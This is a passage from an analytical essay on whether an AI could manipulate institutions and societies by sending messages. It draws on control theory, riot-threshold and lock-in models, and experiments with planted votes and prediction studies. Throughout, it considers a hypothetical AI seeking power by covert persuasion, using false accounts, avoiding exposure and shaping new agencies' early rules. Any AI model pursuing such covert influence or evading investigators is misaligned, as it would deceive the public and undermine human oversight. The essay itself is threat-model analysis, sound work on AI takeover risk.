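where X is the present state, Z a random disturbance and U the operator's push. Suppose a is 1.5 and the disturbance is never larger than 0.1. An operator who learns only whether X is positive or negative can still keep it within 0.1/(1 − 1.5/2), or 0.4, of zero. This bound rises towards infinity as a approaches 2. At exactly 2, a choice between two possible messages at each step is no longer enough and the operator needs a choice of three, so one bit is a floor and not a guarantee of success.

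Kostina and colleagues also allow for rare, very large disturbances. After one, the operator stops pushing and searches wider and wider ranges until they find the state. The error keeps growing during the search, so the operator may then need an enormous push. The theorem sets a requirement only for information and puts no limit on the size of U, so an operator who has enough information may still be too weak to control the system.

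Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general bound, which doesn't depend on the system being linear. They measure disorder by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible state. A coin that might equally well show heads or tails has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of 0. Their result is

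ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without observing the system, and I is the information the controller gathers about the system's state. So each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a coin is in a box, and you can either leave it alone or turn it over. If you can't see the coin, neither action makes heads more likely. If you can see it, you can always finish with heads, using one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. If a friend looks for you but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, each report carries only 0.19 bits, and you finish with heads three times out of four. You would need more than five such independent reports to gather one bit.

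Some actions reduce disorder without any observation. For example, you could glue a coin to the table heads up without knowing how it had landed. This is why the actions in the last section that work however people respond, such as copying a file, are so useful to a planner. A controller limited to small changes in a chaotic system has no such action, because every change it can make still lets the uncertainty spread. Touchette and Lloyd show that it must then gather information at each step at least equal to the Lyapunov exponent, measured in bits. For an error that doubles at each step, the minimum is one bit per step, which agrees with the data-rate theorem.

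Low disorder is necessary for control but not sufficient. If the goal is heads, someone who reliably turns every coin to tails reduces entropy just as much as someone who turns every coin to heads. The bound is therefore most useful for showing that a plan will fail. A system that sends one message and receives no feedback gathers no information about later reactions, so it can do no better than the best action chosen without observing them.

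### What a sender of messages has to work with

Five requirements for steering an unstable system follow from these results: timely observation, enough leverage, a delay shorter than the time errors take to grow, a sound model of how the system will respond from its current state, and the ability to survive mistakes. An AI that can only send messages meets some of these requirements much better than others.

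Only bits about the unstable quantity count toward the theorem's minimum. An AI seems well placed to observe, since it can read millions of emails and even a short one contains hundreds of bits, far more than the minimum. Yet in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a long and honest report from Alice contains none of the bits that count if she hasn't noticed that her manager has begun to worry. If five unstable quantities are developing at once, the AI needs information about all five. People who suspect a trick may also give false answers, which carry less information, as with the unreliable friend.

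Measurements also have to arrive in time. If they reach the operator three steps late in the doubling example, each correction leaves a departure of 0.008, which grows to 0.064 before the next correction. If they arrive ten steps late, the departure may pass 1 before the operator learns of it. Cruder measurements leave less time to correct. If a sender can judge someone's attitude only to within half the tolerable error, the error can reach the limit after one doubling.

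Stein (2003) explains the effect of delay with a stick balanced on a hand. The stick's tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. The tilt of a one-metre stick grows by a factor of 2.7 in about a third of a second, which leaves time to react. The tilt of a ten-centimetre stick grows by the same factor in a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to balance it. Stein's rule of thumb is that the controls should be able to respond about ten times as fast as the instability grows. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a ratio of less than seven and flew only because its designers obtained an exemption from the usual stability standards.

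An AI can reply within seconds, but it still has to wait for other people to act. If a committee meets once a month, the AI gets only one decision a month to learn from. This delay need not matter if the committee's opinions also change slowly, because control depends on how often the AI gets feedback relative to how fast those opinions change. Rumours are harder to control because they can spread much faster than feedback arrives. If the number of people who have heard about a scheme doubles every day, and the schemer gets news once a week, 128 people may know before the schemer finds out that one does.

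Leverage is the condition that messages satisfy least reliably. Suppose the operator in the doubling example can push by at most 0.01 at each step. A departure of 0.008 shrinks to 0.006, then 0.002, then zero. A departure of 0.012 grows to 0.014, 0.018 and 0.026, even though the operator pushes as hard as possible every time. Stein states the general rule that no controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system from every starting point. In 1989 a prototype of the Gripen fighter crashed on landing, and press reports blamed how its control program behaved once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

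Messages can influence a group only as much as its members are willing to act on them. Persuading one member can change the decision of an evenly split committee, but not of a nearly unanimous one. Boccaletti and colleagues describe the same limit in systems with several possible final states, where a small push changes the final state only if the system is near the boundary between two of them. If the boundary is smooth, a 1% push can change the outcome from roughly 1% of starting points. If the boundary is a fractal, with fine structure at every scale, the share can be much larger. In one of their examples, the share grows as the 0.2 power of the size of the push, so a 1% push can change the outcome from roughly 40% of starting points. Outcomes in such a system are very hard to predict, but unusually easy to change for someone who can observe the system closely enough.

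The operator's model of the system can be fairly rough. Suppose an operator tries to cancel a doubling error completely at each step, but each push has s times its intended effect. Each step then multiplies the error by 2(1 − s), so the error shrinks as long as s is between 0.5 and 1.5. The operator can misjudge the strength of every push by almost half and still succeed. If the error quadruples at each step, s must be between 0.75 and 1.25. In either case the operator has to get the direction right, since a push with the opposite effect makes the error grow faster than it would with no push. An AI could learn how people usually respond to a kind of request by trying it on thousands of people. Learning how one particular minister responds would be much harder, because the AI could experiment only on her and she would remember the earlier attempts.

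How serious a mistake is depends on what the system does once control is lost. A chaotic system under Ott and colleagues' method stays within its usual range and eventually returns close to the target, so a failure only causes delay, whereas an unstable aircraft doesn't come back. A manipulator faces both kinds of failure, because a refused request may only delay the plan but discovery can end it. This is why the risk of exposure mattered so much in the earlier calculation on retries.

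Running many conversations at once may protect an AI against the loss of any one of them, but not against a misjudgement shared by every copy of the model. Aircraft designers face the same limit when they install several control computers and let the majority decide. Stein warns that an undiscovered design error common to all the computers can make them fail together, and for this reason the X-29 also carried backup controls of a different kind. Similarly, if something in the way the copies write gives one of them away, investigators could use it to find the rest.

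### Why this is only an analogy for societies

None of these experiments involved a society. In Miyoshi and Sun's simulations, the program forecast the simulated weather with the same equations that generated it. Nobody has such equations for a parliament or a company, and any that someone wrote down would soon be out of date.

Ott and colleagues' method doesn't require equations, which we lack for societies, but the operator must watch the system return to nearly the same state many times, under the same rules, to learn how it responds. Some social processes repeat in this way, such as monthly billing or the handling of routine orders, and a manipulator could study them. A coup, a banking crisis or an AI's first attempt to gain power provides no such record.

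Another difference is the number of variables, which is between one and eight in most of these experiments. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues described the control of spatial patterns, as in turbulent fluids, as an open question. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) has since reported using information-based control to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow near a wall. But people, unlike fluids, can realize that someone is steering them and resist. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd left for future work both systems with many interacting parts and controllers that remember and learn.

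The theorems apply to social systems better than the experiments do. Touchette and Lloyd's bound does not assume a particular system, so it applies to a committee as well as a pendulum, provided that the possible states have probabilities. But the bound can't be calculated for a committee, because nobody knows how fast uncertainty about the committee grows or how much a conversation with one member reduces it. The data-rate theorem depends more on its assumptions. In a linear system, the same calculation covers small and large departures from the target state, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* explains that staying at a point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems in a nonlinear system. For example, someone who can keep an official friendly may be unable to win back an official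 who has turned hostile.

The fact that societies are chaotic doesn't by itself show that manipulation is impossible, since physicists routinely steer chaotic systems, sometimes with pushes smaller than the noise. But these successes aren't evidence that an AI would succeed in steering institutions, because each one depended on good observations, a stable set of rules and a system that didn't act to counter the steering.

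## When small causes change collective outcomes, and whether a deliberate push lasts

No one has measured a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small differences grow) for a political institution such as a parliament, so the evidence on whether societies amplify small differences has to come from other kinds of research. Sociologists and economists have modelled people who copy or try to outguess one another, and have studied how badly participants misjudged revolutions. A few researchers have run the same social process several times, or given randomly chosen people a small head start. In some of these cases one person changes what a hundred others do, while in others a large push has little more effect than a small one.

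### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

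If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, someone still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is that if a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The riot stops growing when

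F(r) = r

This condition has the same form as the one for a self-confirming forecast, and it can also have several solutions. A slight change in the spread of thresholds can remove the lowest solution, and the riot then grows until it reaches the next one. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just over.

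Chance also affects who turns up. If each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, a random crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody with threshold 0, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of such crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, so two cities with the same mix of people could have very different histories of rioting.

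The riot of 100 is more fragile than the riot that stalls at one. When Granovetter's colleagues gave more weight to what a person's friends were doing, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter, but the riot that had stalled at one rarely grew beyond five or ten. When each person in a long chain needs the one before, an accidental change can easily break the chain but is unlikely to restart it.

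The riot may be easy to restart on purpose, however. Suppose someone watching the second crowd sees the riot stall and sends in an accomplice as the second rioter. The two people with threshold 2 then join, making four, and the rest follow. The watcher doesn't need to know anyone's threshold, only that the riot has stalled and that one more person might help. This is the strongest case for the reply from feedback, but the watcher must be able to see the square and have an accomplice there. A wider gap in the thresholds would require more accomplices.

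In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly at their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets them act out of character about 3% of the time, by joining too early, holding back or dropping out. In its simulations of random crowds of 100 at the critical point Granovetter had found, these errors made the outcome easier to predict. When everyone obeyed their thresholds, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost completely and the rest failed to, so the final sizes had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. When people made occasional errors, every crowd reached full participation and the spread fell almost to zero within 25 steps, because somebody always joined early where a missing threshold would otherwise have stopped the riot from growing.

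Unpredictable individuals therefore don't necessarily make an unpredictable crowd. In crowds of 1,000, everyone joined within 10 steps. But in groups of 10, the spread was still 21 points after 100 steps, only slightly less than without the errors. Errors also made some outcomes less predictable in groups with too few people willing to start, because someone would sometimes start by chance. If a manipulator needs a decision from a particular committee, the group is small enough for chance to matter a great deal, but also small enough to watch closely.

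### Governments that look secure

A rioter's threshold becomes visible when the rioter acts, but people under a repressive government have reason to hide what they would do. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this fact and applied it to France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979.

In Kuran's model, people choose which position to take publicly by weighing its rewards and penalties against the discomfort of lying. Those rewards and penalties depend on how many others they think publicly hold the position. Many people who privately hate the government therefore praise it. In one example, the tipping point is 20%. If people believe that 15% of the public sides with the opposition, fewer than 15% will find it worthwhile to do so, and the opposition shrinks to nothing. If they believe the figure is 25%, more than 25% will join,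 and the opposition grows until it includes everyone.

In another example, the tipping point is 50%. A country can move from this second example to the first as private discontent grows or the penalties for dissent weaken. If everyone still supports the government in public, observers would see no change, even though a much smaller event could now bring the government down.

The people with most at stake misjudged these revolutions. A CIA study described the Shah of Iran as very secure 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder but nothing serious. On the day the Russian uprising began, people queuing for food in Petrograd happened to share the streets with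 off-duty soldiers, women marching for Women's Day and 20,000 locked-out factory workers.

Kuran's article appeared months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and he soon used the same argument to explain why the collapse had surprised people. East Europeans who despised their governments had kept quiet, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Once enough of them lost their fear, public opposition could grow very quickly. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October.

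Better information would remove some of this unpredictability. A system that could read millions of private messages might estimate hidden discontent far better than the Shah's police did, but it would still have trouble predicting which event would set off a revolt. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran points out that dozens of people in Tunisia had set themselves on fire before the street vendor whose death started the Arab Spring. The earlier deaths had no such effect, but his was caught on video, and enough Tunisians could relate to it.

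Kuran also gives some support to the reply from feedback. He argues that revolutionary leaders need only sense that discontent is widespread, not know how private opinion is distributed. They learn more as the movement unfolds, much as a business discovers the demand for a new product by selling it. Khomeini concentrated on winning over the Shah's soldiers, whose support mattered more than civilians' support. But Kuran adds that a whole generation of talented leaders may achieve nothing if the tipping point is too far away, and the speed of events surprised even Khomeini.

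Some people join a revolution only because it has become the safer side, and they might desert it just as quickly. Kuran thinks this is why revolutionary governments so often persecute their own supporters. An AI that gained power by triggering a similar shift in allegiance would have the same problem, and would have to keep people from discovering how many others wanted to remove it.

### How large a committed minority has to be

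Researchers have rerun a small kind of social change with opposition groups of different sizes, which nobody can do with a revolution. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, Damon Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and assigned them to 10 separate communities. According to Research Live's *Tip the balance*, each community had 20 to 30 members, who met in random pairs and tried to agree on a name for a person in a photograph. After a group had settled on a name, a committed minority began to insist on another.

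Rufus Pollock's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* describes an experiment in which minorities of about 25% consistently overturned the established name, while smaller minorities generally failed. The theory behind the experiment predicts a lower tipping point when people remember only their last few meetings, so 25% is not a universal threshold. Pollock also notes that critics dispute the popular claim that a quarter of the public is enough to change a society.

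The members of these groups had no attachment to the name they gave up, and nobody's job or safety depended on it. The result is therefore most relevant to small, open groups with little at stake. An AI could make up a quarter of a 24-member online forum by running six false accounts, but in a country of 40 million adults it would need 10 million committed supporters to reach the same share.

### Rivals who never settle down

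Rivals try to anticipate one another, and in models this can produce chaos in the physicists' sense. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who play the same game repeatedly and have 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player gives every move i a score Qᵢ, which changes after each round according to the rule

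new Qᵢ = (1 − α)Qᵢ + average payoff of move i

The payoff is averaged over the opponent's current strategy, and α measures how quickly the player forgets the past. The player chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ), so moves that have yielded high payoffs become more likely, especially if β is large. Economists have found that rules of this type describe reasonably well how people learn in simple games.

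Although these rules contain no randomness, Alice and Bob often failed to settle on a strategy. In some games their strategies cycled, and in others they were chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents. A move might be very likely for a short time and then almost disappear for a long time. Learning was most stable when one player's gain was nearly the other's loss and both forgot quickly, and least stable when their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories.

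Some of this chaos involved so many independent quantities that, in practice, it looked random. Galla and Farmer conjecture that certain games are inherently unlearnable, because no method of learning from past play would let the players settle on stable strategies. That would apply to an AI too, but only if it had nothing except past play to learn from. If Bob could find out Alice's scores another way, such as by reading her messages, he could work out how likely each of her next moves was.

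Whether most games are like this depends on how complicated they are. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) looked for cycles in which each player keeps giving the best answer to the other's last move, as in rock, paper, scissors. When each player had 10 moves to choose from and the payoffs were strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.7), only 2.7% of random games had no such cycles. The frequency of cycles also largely predicted how often six more realistic ways of learning failed to settle.

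Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, proved that the share of random games that settle falls to zero as the number of players or moves grows. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that the conditions for stable learning also narrow as the number of players grows.

These are the closest results to a proof that social life is chaotic, but they are about games with random payoffs. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Since many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, they must differ from random ones. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether the games that people design for themselves also differ from random games. One reason to think they do is that rules often leave people with few moves,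 as when a member of parliament can only vote yes, vote no or abstain in a final vote.

### Lock-in and the price of arriving late

Lock-in happens when an early lead becomes so large that later choices can no longer overturn it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled it in 1989 with two competing technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In a simple version, buyers arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and this preference is worth slightly less to them than ten extra users. Once A is ten users ahead, every later buyer chooses A, including those who naturally prefer B.

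It is certain that one technology will win, but not which. If neither has a lead, each has a 50% chance. If A is ahead by k users, its chance is

(10 + k)/20

Someone who arranges five early users for A raises its chance from 50% to 75%. If B is already 100 users ahead, the same five users make no difference.

The urn described at the start, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of its colour, shows how quickly such an opportunity can pass, even without a point of no return. Suppose that it starts with one red ball and one blue. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n, so the expected share of red after that draw is

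(r + r/n)/(n + 1) = r/n

The expected share of red balls never changes from one draw to the next, so the best estimate of the final share is always the present share. Adding a red ball at the start raises that estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding it when the urn already holds 51 balls of each colour raises the estimate only to 52/103, an increase of about half a percentage point.

| Balls in the urn before the extra red one | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
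|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 62% |
| 102 | 50.5% | 54% |

Even the earliest push only changes the odds. Blue still ends with a majority a quarter of the time, and the person who added the red ball can't tell beforehand whether it will.

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that its layout arose from the mechanical problems of early typewriters, and that it survived because typists learned the keyboard employers owned and employers bought the keyboard typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 that was supposedly much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

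Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They found the Navy's study badly designed and thought Dvorak, then the Navy's expert on such studies, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to recover their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received the same further training, the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a much better keyboard had existed, large employers could have profited by retraining their staff.

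The dispute is about whether the market locked in an inferior product, not whether early events can select a winner. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, the case suggests that an arbitrary choice can last a very long time when the alternatives are about equally good, because nobody gains much by switching. A manipulator who wanted a planted choice to last would then do well to pick one that was hardly worse for its users than the alternatives.

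### The same songs in eight separate worlds

The keyboard market developed only once, so we can't observe whether it would have turned out differently a second time. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) avoided this problem by creating several copies of a music market. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world began at zero.

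Different songs won in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. The researchers measured quality by the downloads of visitors who saw no counts. By that measure, "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best by quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the site listed songs by number of downloads instead of in random order, popularity became more unequal and less predictable.

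Colbaugh and Glass (2009) conclude in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* that forecasters who look only at the qualities of songs, films or political movements will often fail, and that accurate prediction, if it is possible at all, must also account for how people influence one another. This is a problem for anyone who has to fix a plan in advance, because the information that matters doesn't exist until people start choosing. It is less of a problem for someone who can watch the first few hundred choices before acting.

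Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of deliberately manipulating songs' apparent popularity in a further experiment with 12,207 participants. They let a genuine ranking form, then reversed it in two new worlds, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least popular. They made no further changes to the counts. Compared with a world that kept the true ranking, most of the promoted songs became more popular and most of the demoted songs became less popular.

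However, the very best songs recovered much of their popularity in the long run, so the false ranking did not fully sustain itself. Visitors to the worlds with the false ranking also downloaded fewer songs overall. The false ranking had the most effect where people had only a weak reason to prefer one song to another. Someone promoting a plainly bad proposal would have to keep promoting it, and might drive people away altogether.

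### Planted votes and unearned success

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested a smaller intervention on a real news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single false vote and left the others alone. The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average.

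False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They led to some further down-votes, but also to enough up-votes from people correcting the apparent injustice to cancel the difference. False up-votes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or general news.

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave randomly chosen people early advantages on four websites. On the funding site Kickstarter, they took 200 new projects that nobody had yet supported and donated to a random half. Those projects were about twice as likely as the rest to receive donations from other people. The researchers also signed random petitions, gave awards to a random selection of Wikipedia's most productive editors, and rated random product reviews as very helpful. In all four settings, early success led to more success.

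But larger gifts achieved little more than small ones. A Kickstarter project that received donations from several people at the start did not do much better than one that received a single donation. This suggests that early advantages don't snowball without limit. Once the first sign of support has removed a doubt, further signs apparently add little. A weak push can therefore be worth the money to a manipulator, but spending more doesn't buy proportionally more influence.

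Neither team tested whether a push changes what people believe about important matters, which trials of political persuasion measure more directly. Each team measured success on the website where it had intervened. Nobody has followed a planted vote through several institutions to see whether any recognisable effect remained.

### Rules, habits and rivals

Most small disturbances in a society have no large effect. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) notes that interactions can weaken a stimulus as well as amplify it.

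Habit weakens disturbances by making people less sensitive to small influences, such as a passing remark. A typist who has used one keyboard for years will not switch because a colleague does, and an official who has always asked for two signatures will probably ask for them again tomorrow. But habit also makes the official's response easier to predict, which helps anyone planning to exploit it.

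Rules often turn many different causes into the same outcome. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, it fails with either 35 or 55, so a message that wins over 20 members and raises its support from 35 to 55 doesn't change the outcome. As with the evenly split committee described earlier, one member's vote matters only when the count is close to the threshold, and someone who can count the votes in advance can tell when it is.

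Rules can also conceal growing instability. Before 1789 the French authorities tolerated street riots as long as the rioters limited the violence and stayed out of certain districts. As Kuran describes, the rioters always respected these limits, and the riots seemed no threat to the king. But the order depended on people believing the government would enforce the limits. Once that belief weakened, little else could stop a riot from growing.

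Rivals can cancel a push completely. If an opponent adds a blue ball to the urn each time a manipulator adds a red one, the expected share stays at one half. A competing firm that can win customers by exposing a bad product has a reason to push back even if it doesn't know that anyone planned the product's success. But Pangallo and colleagues found that competition also tends to keep complicated games from settling. A rival may therefore stop the manipulator from getting the intended result without making the actual result easier to predict.

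### Acting early without seeing the path

Path dependence hinders a manipulator who needs a particular sequence of events. Suppose a plan requires red to end with a majority in ten separate urns, and the manipulator can add one red ball to each at the start. This raises the chance of success in each urn from 50% to 75%, but the chance of success in all ten rises only from 0.1% to 5.6%, so the plan still fails about 94% of the time.

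The same pushes work well for a manipulator who needs only a favourable average. Across 100 such urns, red would end with a majority in about 75, and almost certainly in more than 60. An AI that talks to millions of people could support a thousand new petitions, committees or software projects and put its later effort into the ones that grew, without having to know beforehand which those would be. But the ones that grew might not include the one its plan required.

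On balance, path dependence helps a manipulator who arrives early, has many opportunities and is flexible about where it succeeds, but it hinders one who arrives after the early events have had their effect. Parties, ministries and large firms have been shaped by decades of such events, so a newcomer's actions change them little. A new agency writing its first procedures, or a new software project deciding who may approve changes, is much easier to influence. People also tend to make these early choices quickly and with little scrutiny, because nobody yet knows that they will matter.

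## How accurately lives, cultural success and world events have been predicted

Models of riots and urns show how social outcomes could become unpredictable. To measure how unpredictable real outcomes are, researchers have collected forecasts about people's lives, the spread of online posts and events in world politics, then scored them against what happened. In most cases the forecasts did little better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average or assuming that nothing would change.

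Many of these studies report R², which compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts)/(sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

Perfect forecasts have an R² of 1. Forecasts no more accurate than predicting the average every time have an R² of 0, which marks the prediction horizon, and less accurate ones score below 0. If an event is rare, a forecaster can be right nearly every time and still score below 0. Suppose that 6% of families lose their homes. Predicting that no family will is right 94% of the time but has a mean squared error of 0.06. Giving every family a 6% chance has an error of 0.0564, so the first forecast has an R² of about −0.06.

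### Six years in the lives of American children

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children between birth and age 9, and had recorded 12,942 variables for each family.

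The 160 teams predicted six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer took job training. The teams could study the results for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for others. This made the task easier than real forecasting, in which nobody has seen any results from the year being predicted.

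The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also tried a simple formula with only four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome or a similar one measured at age 9. The winning entries were only slightly more accurate than this formula, and many other entries were less accurate. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

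In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, in case the original six had been unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The models' median gain over a formula that used only the single most informative variable was 0.01.

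To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the child's grades were far from what the best algorithm had predicted. They divide prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical. Suppose two children have the same record, but one gets an average grade of 2 and the other gets 4. The best possible forecast for both is 3, which misses each by 1, so the irreducible error, measured as mean squared error, is 1. If the forecaster has learned the wrong rule and predicts 3.5, the misses are 1.5 and 0.5, and the mean squared error is 1.25, of which the extra 0.25 is learning error.

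Some of the irreducible error came from events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Other causes were present earlier, but the survey missed them or recorded them crudely. One girl's elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl chose "not very close", the lowest option, to describe a relationship with her mother that included physical fights and calls to the police.

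Charles's case is the most useful for the dispute about feedback. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. Nobody, including the best of the 160 teams, could have predicted this from his record at age 9. But his mother noticed and corrected the problem within months by banning him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

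Lundberg and colleagues doubt that more data would easily solve the problem. Extra variables reduce irreducible error but make the right rule harder to learn. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only the effects of each variable and each pair, a computer would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error, as in the case of Bella's father.

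### Whole countries' records

Governments in Denmark and the Netherlands hold records on millions of people, which should make it much easier to train a model to predict lives. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used the health, work, income and address records of about 6 million Danes from 2008 to 2015. They wrote each life as a sequence of events and trained a model on the sequences, much as developers train a language model on text. They then used the model to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years.

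The model scored 0.41 on a measure similar to a correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and beat the best older method by 11%. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible after all. But if the score is treated as a correlation and squared, it gives a rough R² of 0.17, no higher than the best R² for predictions of American children's grades.

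A newer model predicts only the next event in a person's life. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that the model correctly predicted both the event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, about three times as often as the closest competing deep-learning model. When the next event was death, the model was right in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the next-best method. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

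In the most informative of these studies, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some worked from a survey of 1,382 people, and others from government registers covering nearly 6 million. The F1 score in the table combines the first two rows, and a perfect model would score 1.

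| | Government registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| Share of actual parents whom the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| F1 score of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 score using only basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 score using only people's stated intentions | not available | 0.64 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

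The survey sample had a higher share of parents, which raises its F1 score, but its best model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. This was mainly because the survey had asked people whether and when they meant to have children. Predictions based on that answer alone were better than those of most submitted models. An AI that can talk to someone can ask the same sort of question, and may learn more from one honest answer than from decades of official records, but people have less reason to be honest about whether they would help with something suspicious.

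Sivak and colleagues estimated how accurately anyone could predict who will have a child by simulating people who all knew whether they wanted one and acted on it. Chance determined only how soon they conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The best possible forecaster would still have made mistakes, though far fewer than real forecasters did.

The first row of the table matters more to a manipulator than the second. Someone who can choose whom to rely on has to be right about the people they pick, but doesn't have to identify everyone who would help. If a plan needs five people to behave as predicted, and the predictions are independent, it succeeds 62% of the time when each prediction is 91% reliable and 5% of the time when each is 55% reliable. Even at 91%, a much longer fixed plan, like the 20-step plan described earlier, would usually fail.

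### Tweets before and after they start to spread

The spread of a post more closely resembles the story of the single remark, since each person has to react to the one before. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would retweet a link. They used 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

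Facts about a tweet's content had almost no predictive value, with an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about its author, such as the number of followers, raised the R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the author's average number of past retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined. Even with all of this information, more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

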